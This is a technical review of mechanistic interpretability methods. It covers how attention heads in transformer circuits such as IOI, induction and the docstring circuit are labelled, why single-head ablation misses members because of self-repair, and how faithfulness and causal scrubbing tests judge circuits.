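All 26 heads have the same label, but the evidence for some is much weaker than for others. For most groups, Wang and colleagues describe the effects as large or significant without giving a minimum. The name movers have far larger effects than most other heads, so the lack of a minimum matters little for them. The cutoff matters more for the backup heads because most of them contribute little. For this group, Wang and colleagues set a threshold of 2%, left out heads that already belonged to another group, and kept the remaining eight, a choice they call arbitrary.

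The eight backup heads do not all behave alike. Four resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies that, which on its own favours the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of 9.7, which seems to copy the second "John" in the main text but writes against that name in an appendix. They add that the exact choice of backup heads hardly changes how the circuit behaves. That helps their account of the mechanism, but in a list used for scoring, each of these eight heads counts as much as 9.9 does.

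Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are also borderline. Wang and colleagues found them in a separate search of the S-inhibition heads' keys, although they had found that the values mattered most. They call all three heads "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clear than those of the other heads in their groups. Head 5.8, for example, puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the word after the first "John". Wang and colleagues hypothesize that these heads strengthen the position signal. If they had skipped the S-inhibition heads' keys, as they skipped the name movers' keys, they would probably have left all three heads out of the circuit.

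The negative name movers have large effects, so whether they belong in the circuit depends on how it is defined rather than on the evidence. They belong if the circuit should contain everything that affects the choice between the two names, but not if it should contain only what produces "Mary".

Researchers also disagree about heads that contribute only through other heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) ranked the heads of a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters and took the top six as candidates for the circuit that continues repeated sequences. Ablating all six cut accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, while ablating a matched random set cut it to 10.6%. Three of the six were induction heads, and ablating any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The other three were previous token heads. Ablating any one of these lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, and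 Xu counts them as false positives. Wang and colleagues, however, included previous token heads in the IOI circuit because the induction heads rely on them. Xu acknowledges that heads like these can act upstream of the behaviour, so the disagreement is largely about what counts as a member of the circuit.

It is therefore unsurprising that the number of heads varies. Wang and colleagues report 28 heads in seven groups in the abstract they submitted to ICLR and in their abstract for a NeurIPS workshop, but 26 in the full paper described here. Haklay and colleagues use 18.

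### Twelve heads pass the test and six go in

A statistical test might replace such judgements. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) used one on a model with only 16 heads, in four layers of four. The model classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from a high-energy collision, by whether a top quark produced them.

Rai and Ganguly zeroed each head in turn and measured how much this lowered the model's logit difference between "top quark" and "background", averaging over 5,000 top-quark jets and five training runs. Heads 0.1 and 1.3 had the largest effects, at 1.49 and 1.47. They report that twelve of the 16 heads passed a two-sigma test, meaning the effect was at least twice its standard deviation across the five runs. They took the six heads with the largest effects (0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 3.3) as the candidate circuit, but did not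 explain why they stopped at six.

The significance test alone could not have determined which heads belong to the circuit. It checks whether an effect differs reliably from zero, and the results varied so little between runs (the standard deviations were about 0.05) that an effect of 0.11 would pass, even though the largest is more than ten times that size. Most heads in a small network have some measurable effect. The test is also not entirely mechanical. Rai and Ganguly list head 2.0 as non-significant, although its effect of −0.113, with a standard deviation of 0.054, is slightly more than two standard deviations below zero. They may have counted only heads whose removal hurts performance.

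Rai and Ganguly then used patching to assign roles to the six heads. They did not patch the other ten, so this step could not have revealed a missing member. The roles are also sensitive to the gap in logit difference used to normalise the patching effects. To make the corrupted inputs, they replaced a jet's particles with those of another jet, which changed the average logit difference only from 0.021 to 0.089. Dividing by such a small gap inflates every normalised effect. Restoring head 0.1 gave a score of 4.25, where 1 is full recovery, but shifted the logit difference by only about 0.29. A milder corruption gave scores with the same signs but smaller magnitudes.

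The six-head circuit reached an AUROC of 0.953 with the other ten heads zeroed, compared with 0.979 for the full model. The AUROC here is the probability that the model scores a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. Rai and Ganguly also tried 200 random sets of six heads. These averaged 0.869, but eight did at least as well as the chosen circuit. If the sample is representative, about 320 of the 8,008 possible six-head sets would match or beat it. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that they ran no proper minimality test.

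They also built the circuit up one head at a time. Adding head 1.3 fifth raised the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.947, a bigger gain than the second, third or fourth head gave. They infer that head 1.3 is useful only when the heads that feed it are present, but testing one order of addition cannot establish this.

Xu's screen for induction heads uses a different kind of cut-off but has the same problem. A head passes if it attends to the relevant position at least 50 times as much as it would if it spread its attention evenly. Three heads of Pythia 1B pass at 50, six pass at 30, and eleven pass at 10. The three heads account for 94% of the ablation effect, and Xu regards the six as the full circuit. But the intact model answers only 4.05% of the 2,000 test sequences correctly, so the remaining 6% of the effect amounts to at most about five sequences, which is very little evidence for adding three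 more heads to the circuit.

### Why ablating one head at a time misses members

A better threshold does not help if the measured effect is misleading. Wang and colleagues' 5% result shows that an ablation can badly understate a head's role. Even someone who ablated all three name movers together might have concluded they were unimportant. Path patching avoided this error because it measures a head's direct contribution, without letting later heads compensate. However, it revealed the backup heads only after the name movers were ablated.

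In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when one ablates the layer and recomputes the layers after it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose the input they got from the ablated layer.

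Two kinds of response account for the difference. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 then contributed much more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when the heads supporting that answer were gone. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest.

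The two responses have different implications for a label. If another head takes over, the model can do the ablated head's job in more than one way. The MLP response need not involve a substitute. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In that case the ablation correctly measures the component's net effect, and the direct effect overstates it.

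Nobody has fully explained why models compensate for damage that they never encounter in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and might therefore teach it to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, which they say disproves the hypothesis. Their result shows that compensation doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

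McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, but circuit labels usually apply to single heads. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not show up in the output. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families.

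Some of the self-repair has nothing to do with other heads. In Pythia-1B it occurs even for heads in the last layer, which have no head or MLP after them. All that remains is the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution gets larger. If the head's direct effect changes by ΔDE, the logit changes by

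Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

How often this happens depends on the replacement value. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that, averaged over many layers, the rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They suggest either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

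Self-repair also varies a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeds the head's original contribution, so the model does better without the head. Rushing and Nanda aren't very worried about what this means for circuits, because a few heads usually matter so much that they stand out anyway, but they are more concerned about borderline heads. If self-repair hides most of one head's effect and little of another's, a threshold may include the less important head and leave out the other.

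From anecdotal evidence, they suspect that previous token and induction heads are not subject to self-repair. If that is right, single-head ablation is most misleading for heads near the output, such as the name movers.

Rushing and Nanda also question the distinction between name movers and backup name movers. On more general text, some of the backup heads move names even when nothing is ablated. When Rushing and Nanda gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began to move names on IOI prompts too. They tentatively suggest that both groups respond to the same signal that the sentence needs a name, and that the name movers remove this signal once they have acted. On this view, "backup" describes what these heads do on IOI prompts and is not a fixed property.

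### Four heads that matter together

Xu's smallest model shows the problem in numbers. It has 51 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads, and it trained on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task. A prompt gives a secret code near the start and asks for it later, and the model has to produce the code. Xu zeroed four heads in the first layer, one at a time and then together, and measured accuracy after 4,000 training steps:

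| Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| 0.3 | 0.831 |
| 0.6 | 0.807 |
| 0.14 | 0.772 |
| 0.15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 |

The four individual drops in accuracy add up to 0.366, but removing the heads together lowers accuracy by 0.692, nearly twice as much. Ablating head 0.3 alone gives exactly the accuracy that Xu found with a random set of heads from the same layer, so a search that tested heads one by one would have excluded it. The other twelve heads in the layer seem to add almost nothing, since removing all 16 is only slightly worse than removing the four. Removing the four together also had a large effect at other points in training, lowering accuracy from 0.982 to 0.396 at step 800 and from 0.995 to 0.173 at step 10,000.

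Xu describes this as redundancy, which may be right, but accuracy is weak evidence for it. Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, so four heads that each add a fixed amount to the logit of the correct code could produce the same pattern without any compensation. Logit differences could distinguish compensation from a logit margin large enough to absorb the loss of one head. The distinction matters less for deciding membership, because head 0.3 contributes in either case and a single ablation fails to show it.

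The obvious remedy is to ablate heads in groups, but somebody has to choose the groups, and this model's 128 heads form 10,668,000 possible sets of four. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by ablating the members they had already found and searching again, but they describe such a search only for the name movers, and the procedure has no stopping rule.

Xu chose the four heads by measuring how their outputs varied, without ablating anything. For each head, Xu collected the outputs on 2,000 prompts at the point where the model has to recall the code, and calculated their participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. The ratio is close to 1 for a head that outputs nearly the same vector on every prompt. For the four heads, it rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task. The gap between the ratio's lowest and highest values was at least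 19.9 for each of the four heads and 12.0 for the next head, so the cut-off was easy to place.

This signal was less reliable in other training runs. Xu trained the same architecture six times from different random seeds, and each run produced a different set of candidates. By contrast, Rai and Ganguly report that the same six heads ranked highest in all five runs of their jet model. This is surprising because the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so there is no reason to expect the same function to end up in the same numbered head each time unless the runs start from the same weights. Rai and Ganguly describe the five models as independent.

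In one of Xu's other runs, the candidates were 6.1, 6.10, 7.9 and 7.15. Ablating them lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Ablating 0.3, 0.6, 0.14 and 0.15 in the same model lowered it to 0.251, although the participation ratio had not picked out any of those heads in that run. Xu concludes that both models use these four first-layer heads for the task. But the random control heads came from layers 6 and 7, so ablating any other four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy just as much.

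## Checking the labels against attention patterns and weights

Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on a head. One can also examine the head itself by measuring where it attends and working out from its weights what it does with the information there. Neither method changes the model, so backup heads and other forms of self-repair cannot distort the results.

### Scoring induction heads

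Induction heads have a standard test of this kind. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens matter because in ordinary text a head could pass by attending to words that often follow the current one.

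For the prefix-matching score, Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, and repeat them four times after a start token. They then measure how much attention each token pays to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. Their description could also be read to mean the tokens before the earlier copies, which would give a very different score. One also has to add up each token's attention to all those following tokens before averaging. A token in the fourth repeat has three earlier copies, so averaging each attention weight separately would cap the score at 0.5, and the paper reports scores as high as 0.94.

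The copying score is calculated by running the head on 25 random tokens and multiplying its output by the model's final matrix, which gives the head's direct effect on every logit. The mean effect is subtracted, and negative values are set to zero. The score is the attended token's share of the total increase across the tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It excludes any effect the head has through later layers.

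A head's prefix-matching and copying scores can differ a lot. In a 13-billion-parameter model, a head that copies text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying, while a head that helps translate between English, French and German scored 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues count both as induction heads, and suspect that later layers have to process the translation head's output further. They acknowledge that the scores form a continuum, so a yes-or-no label again needs a cut-off.

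### One repeated sequence by hand

Given a start token followed by "pen lake nine pen", a two-layer model with no MLPs that has learned induction should predict "lake".

In the first layer, a previous token head copies each token's identity to the next position, into a separate part of the residual stream:

| Position | Token | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | nothing |
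| 1 | pen | start |
| 2 | lake | pen |
| 3 | nine | lake |
| 4 | pen | nine |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 computes its query from the current token, "pen", and its keys from the last column. Only position 2 matches. Suppose a match gives an attention score of 5 and every other position gets 0. The weight on "lake" is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) ≈ 0.97,

and this 0.97 is what the prefix-matching score records. Suppose also that the head adds 4 times its attention weight to the logit of whatever it attends to. It adds about 3.9 to "lake", 0.05 to "pen" and 0.03 to "nine", so "lake" wins easily.

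This mechanism needs more than one layer because, without the previous token head, the key at position 2 would contain only "lake" and its position, and a query for "pen" would match the two copies of "pen" instead. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) still describes the same steps.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

In such a small model one can check this account without running any text. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the final matrix that turns vectors into logits. For the induction head, the product

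W_U W_O W_V W_E

is a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends to another. If the head copies, the large positive entries should lie on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same.

A second table describes the matching. It combines the induction head's query and key matrices with the output and value matrices of the previous token head:

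W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (W_O W_V)_prev W_E.

Each entry shows how strongly a current token attends to a position just after a given token. Prefix matching requires a strong diagonal here too.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise the table by its eigenvalues λ, often as Σλ / Σ|λ|. This ratio is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a random matrix. Olsson and colleagues report that all the induction heads in the small models they had analysed earlier have positive eigenvalues in both tables. In small attention-only models, the two behavioural scores also correlate well with measures computed from the weights. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, so in larger models the label is based on behaviour.

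Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that a head copies every token. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets the maximum ratio of 1, but attending to the first of its two tokens lowers that token's own logit by 1.

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 rely on an earlier head that finds duplicates, instead of a previous token head. The earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and passes on their position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Its attention pattern on repeated text is the same with either kind of earlier head, so a researcher can't tell from a high prefix-matching score which earlier heads to label as members of the circuit.

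Where the standard mechanism does apply, the weights can have a very simple structure. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a modified two-layer transformer trained on a minimal task. It proves that training moves the weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace, and finds that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head.

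Labels fit less neatly in models trained on ordinary text. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a replication in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His team replaced heads' attention patterns in two-layer attention-only models with idealised ones, and measured how much of the loss increase from ablating each head this recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous token head. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Letting it also match on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter or so of the induction head's contribution depended on attention that the textbook description leaves out.

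Ablation broadly supports the label. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the improvement in prediction from early to late in a text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result in larger models. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. These results are good evidence for the label as applied to the group, but they do not confirm it for each head.

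However, the main ablations by Olsson and colleagues would be a poor test of the previous token heads. These ablations zeroed a head's output but held every later attention pattern at its original value. A previous token head contributes mainly by shaping the induction head's attention pattern, so freezing that pattern preserves most of the head's contribution, and the head would look dispensable if judged by this ablation alone.

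### One head with two roles

Heimersheim and Janiak studied a four-layer attention-only model that completes Python docstrings, the text that documents a function. If a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has described the first two, the next name should be "files". They found the important heads by patching, then used attention patterns to work out what each one does. For example, heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend from the end of the prompt to all the arguments in the function definition, but about twice as much to the correct one.

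Head 1.4 behaved like a previous token head in the function definition and like an induction head at the end of the prompt. Heimersheim and Janiak tested it on short prompts made of a token S, three random words, and S again. From the second S, an induction head should attend to the word after the first S, and a previous token head should attend to the word just before the second S. Head 1.4 followed the induction pattern when S was "param", the keyword that introduces each argument in the docstring. When S was a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, it attended to the start token, which they interpret as the head being inactive. Head 1.4 would probably get a low prefix-matching score on random tokens, even though the circuit uses it for induction.

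A head's attention pattern can be misleading. Head 0.5 looks like a duplicate token head, and patching it changed the logit difference by up to 1.1. But when Heimersheim and Janiak forced it to attend only to the current token, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. The head contributes mainly by transforming the current token's vector, and its attention to duplicates hardly matters.

Head 2.3 attends to all the arguments in the definition without favouring the right one, so they judged it inessential. Their eight-head circuit chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% by chance. Adding head 1.0 raised the circuit's accuracy to 48%, and also adding heads 0.1 and 2.3 raised it to 58%. Evidently, a head can help even if it only narrows the choice to the arguments.

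Turning such a description into labels takes further guesswork. The code documented in *Docstring official* lists the circuit's edges for use as a standard. Where the original post didn't specify token positions, the programmer included every position between an argument in the definition and the end of the prompt. Some "yes" labels therefore reflect a gap in the description rather than a finding.

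### Two algorithms for modular addition

Weights can also leave the algorithm open. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers a and b modulo 113, so that sums start again from 0 on reaching 113. The embedding matrix turned out to place the numbers around a few circles, representing a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a handful of frequencies w. The model then combines the two numbers using identities such as

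cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb).

The logit for each possible answer c is roughly a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), which all peak when c is correct.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that learn the same kind of circles but use them differently. These networks start from the average of the two vectors, where

½ (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2).

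The extra factor depends on a − b, so a frequency contributes little to the answer when that factor is close to zero. Small changes in the training settings or the starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned. Both algorithms produce circles in the embedding matrix, so finding the circles doesn't show which one the network uses, but checking whether the logits vary with a − b would.

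### The smallest IOI circuits

One version of IOI uses models small enough to inspect directly. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained them on sequences such as "John Mary John". After a separator, the model must answer "Mary". The vocabulary has six names and two special tokens, and the residual stream has eight dimensions. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads and the same number of parameters, the model answered perfectly. All 60 possible sequences were in the training data, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model learned a general rule.

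Adhikari assigned roles to the two heads from their attention patterns, their direct effects on the logits and the eigenvalues of their matrices. The first head attends to both names in the opening pair and raises the logits of both. The second mostly raises the right name's logit and lowers the wrong one's, so the wrong name roughly cancels when the two outputs are summed. Adhikari concedes that the roles overlap, since the second head also raises both names to some extent.

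The averaged attention patterns show the contrasting head attending to the last name and to whichever name in the opening pair does not recur. Adhikari concludes that the head finds the unrepeated name dynamically, but I don't think a one-layer model can do that. The query at the separator is always the same, and each key depends only on the name and its position. The ratio of attention between "John" and "Mary" in the opening pair therefore cannot depend on which of them comes next.

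Averaging can produce the pattern anyway. Suppose the head gives "John" nine times the weight of "Mary", and gives the last position three times the weight of the other two. Ignoring the special tokens, the attention is:

| Sequence | First name | Second name | Last name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary John | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mary John Mary | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

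The head is biased toward "John", so on average it seems to favor the unrepeated second name over the repeated first one. The task doesn't require detecting the repeated name. One head could add both names in the opening pair while the other subtracts the last name, which leaves the right answer.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, where the later head can use the earlier head's output. Removing the earlier head's contribution to the later head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for values and 27% for keys. This suggests that the contributions to queries and values matter most, although the abstract attributes the result mainly to the interaction between queries and keys.

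### Sharp attention without a large effect

A pattern score measures only a head's attention weights, not the vectors the head moves. It can show what the head attends to on the text tested, though, as with head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, the description may not hold on a wider range of text. The score cannot show that the output depends on the head, because the vector the head moves may be close to zero, later layers may not use it, or another head may supply the same information.

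In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. The version they studied has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between columns. They used entropy to measure how concentrated each head's attention was, scaled so that 0 means all the attention goes to one place and 1 means it is spread evenly. On a task where the model had to predict a · b + c from three columns, heads 0.0 and 0.2 both had an entropy of 0.22. Ablating 0.0 had almost no effect, but ablating 0.2 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of any head outside its numbered series.

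Entropy is a weaker measure than a prefix-matching score because it doesn't measure where the attention goes. Heads 0.0 and 0.2 may be equally selective about different columns. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues suggest plotting the attention weights directly as a next step. They don't state what they replaced the ablated outputs with, so part of the effect of ablating head 0.2 could come from losing a constant that later layers depend on.

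Activation patching, which restored heads one at a time in a corrupted run, gave a third ranking. Heads 6.2 and 13.0 had the largest effects, at 0.228 standard deviations each, followed by 12.1 at 0.196. By this measure, no group of heads with the same number stands out across layers, and restoring head 2 has its largest effect in a different layer from the one where removing it does the most damage.

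Gupta, Kumar and colleagues conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. The comparison between 0.0 and 0.2 supports "not sufficient", but their other results count against "necessary". On a second task, with 50 columns, the heads numbered 1 never had a reported entropy below 0.63. Yet ablating one of them, 17.1, had a larger effect (0.035) than ablating any of the heads numbered 0 (at most 0.023), whose attention was at times much sharper.

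## Testing the labelled heads as a whole

Even if each head does what researchers think it does, the list may leave out heads that the task requires or include heads that it doesn't. Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit as a whole against three criteria, and most later tests refine these criteria or respond to their weaknesses.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model and C the circuit, which one runs by mean-ablating every head outside it. F(M) and F(C) are their average logit differences over IOI sentences. C \ K is the circuit with a further set of heads K ablated, and M \ K is the full model with the same heads ablated. Wang and colleagues define the criteria as follows:

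- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

"Interpretability in the Wild" reports F(M) = 3.56 for the full model and a gap of 0.46 between the model and the circuit. The circuit therefore scores about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's score, and papers usually quote this percentage as the faithfulness of the IOI circuit.

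Completeness is meant to catch the OR case, in which either of two routes is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only the first route is perfectly faithful. But ablating the first route in both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail while the model still answers correctly, which shows that the circuit left out a route.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets and each functional group, and found only small gaps. They also ran a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to maximise the gap. The search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the whole logit difference of the full model, so the circuit fails the completeness criterion. The sets it found mix heads from several groups (one contained 10.7, 5.5, 2.2 and 4.11), and the researchers could not work out from them what the circuit was missing.

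A naive circuit, tested for comparison, had only 13 heads and left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three "fuzzy" heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone would favour the naive circuit. The naive circuit was less complete when tested with random sets and functional groups, but under the greedy search both circuits had similarly large completeness gaps.

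The minimality criterion is fairly easy to pass because the experimenter may choose a different K for each head. With the name movers and negative heads already ablated, ablating head 11.9 lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. That drop is only about 1% of F(M), but it is enough for the head to pass. A head can also pass if ablating it raises the logit difference, since the formula takes an absolute value. With 9.9 and 10.0 already ablated, ablating 9.6 raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Wang and colleagues conclude that every head has a nontrivial effect, but acknowledge that some contributions are small.

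The 87% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's table of minimality scores. For head 9.9, K is empty, so the starting value should be the score of the complete circuit. The table gives this value as 2.62 rather than 3.10, and a score of 2.62 would make the circuit 74% faithful. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Measuring the IOI circuit again

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the method. They measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, which was 87% in the original test.

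| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only when ablating heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of distinguishing the positions that the circuit names | Consistently lower |
| Use more three-name sentences to compute the mean | Higher |
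| Test only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than for sentences in which it comes second |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The first change is the most relevant to what the circuit is supposed to be. Wang and colleagues describe particular connections between the heads, but they tested the circuit by ablating heads. This leaves every connection between two labelled heads intact, even one that the circuit does not include, such as a direct connection from the previous token head 2.2 to the name mover 9.9. Ablating connections instead of heads removes these extra connections. Miller and colleagues consider this version, with the token positions kept separate, the best match for the original hypothesis. Its median score was well over 100%.

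The score rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. The original test used around seven sentences per template. An average over so few sentences presumably still reflects the particular names in them, which would push the model towards wrong answers. Different samples might also explain the difference between 3.10 and 2.62.

The last change in the table is only to the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4.5 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 3 / 3.25, so the circuit recovers 92%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%.

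I don't think either number is satisfactory. A percentage for each prompt becomes very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and is meaningless on the 0.7% of prompts where the model prefers the wrong name. Averaging the logit differences first avoids this, but then prompts on which the circuit scores too high can cancel those on which it scores too low. Averaging the absolute gap between circuit and model on each prompt would avoid both problems.

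Scores on individual prompts vary widely, so a lot can cancel out in the average. With the method held fixed, Miller and colleagues found that the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50%. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit is reasonably faithful on average but not on many individual sentences, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested IOI circuits on different kinds of sentence, including passive sentences and ones with three people, and found that a given circuit's score also changed with the kind of sentence.

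The effects of these choices vary between circuits, so one can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment. Distinguishing token positions raised the scores of the IOI circuit but sharply lowered those of the docstring circuit. Miller and colleagues infer that the docstring circuit does significant computation at positions its description leaves out. They also retested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy was 0% with resample ablation, far lower than with mean ablation. The replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they steered the model towards a specific wrong answer. The researchers who found that circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to list every component, so the result does not refute their findings.

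### Why a score above 100% is a warning

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the model rather than how well it performs IOI, so a score of 114% is as far off as 86%. A score above 100% means that something outside the circuit normally lowers the logit difference, or that the replacement activations raise it.

When Wang and colleagues removed the negative name movers (heads 10.7 and 11.10) from the circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, or 114% of the full model's.

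Errors can also offset each other. Then removing the induction head 5.9 as well lowers the logit difference to 3.33, or 94%. The complete circuit scores 2.62 in the same table, so leaving out three of the labelled heads makes the circuit look considerably more faithful. Two of the omissions raise the score, and the third partly offsets that increase.

A good faithfulness score therefore means that the labelled heads are together enough to produce roughly the right average with this ablation and on these prompts. It provides little evidence that each labelled head belongs in the circuit, since including an unnecessary head may not change the total. It also provides little evidence that the omitted heads don't belong, since their effects may cancel out or they may act only as backups. The score doesn't test what the labelled heads do, because they all run normally and could be contributing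 in a way nobody has described.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way to test what each component does as well as whether it belongs to the circuit. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of human-understandable steps and specifies which component of the model corresponds to each step. The hypothesis determines which activations the researcher should be able to swap without affecting the model's performance.

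Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is. Component C plays no relevant part. The test makes two kinds of replacement:

1. It replaces the output of a component with its output on another input that gives the same result for that step. On the input (5, 6, 7), A can take its output from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
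2. It replaces anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its value on a random input. This applies to the output of C, and also to the second and third numbers as they enter A.

The algorithm works back from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. Ordinary resample ablation of everything outside a circuit makes only the second kind of replacement.

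Wang and colleagues made some swaps of this type when they replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions. A full causal scrubbing test of the IOI circuit would make every such swap at once, for all seven groups of heads.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that three heads pass on the important information. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the sequence starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed brackets, while head 2.1 checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The scrubbed model recovered 93% of the normal model's performance, where 0% is the normal model's performance with the labels shuffled. Adding a claim about where 1.0 and 2.0 get their information reduced this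 to 88%, adding one about 2.1 instead reduced it to 84%, and adding both reduced it to 72%. With both claims added, a single run combined activations from as many as 51 inputs.

More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so they should score lower. The method sets no passing score. Redwood Research considers the claims about the bracket model reasonably but not completely accurate.

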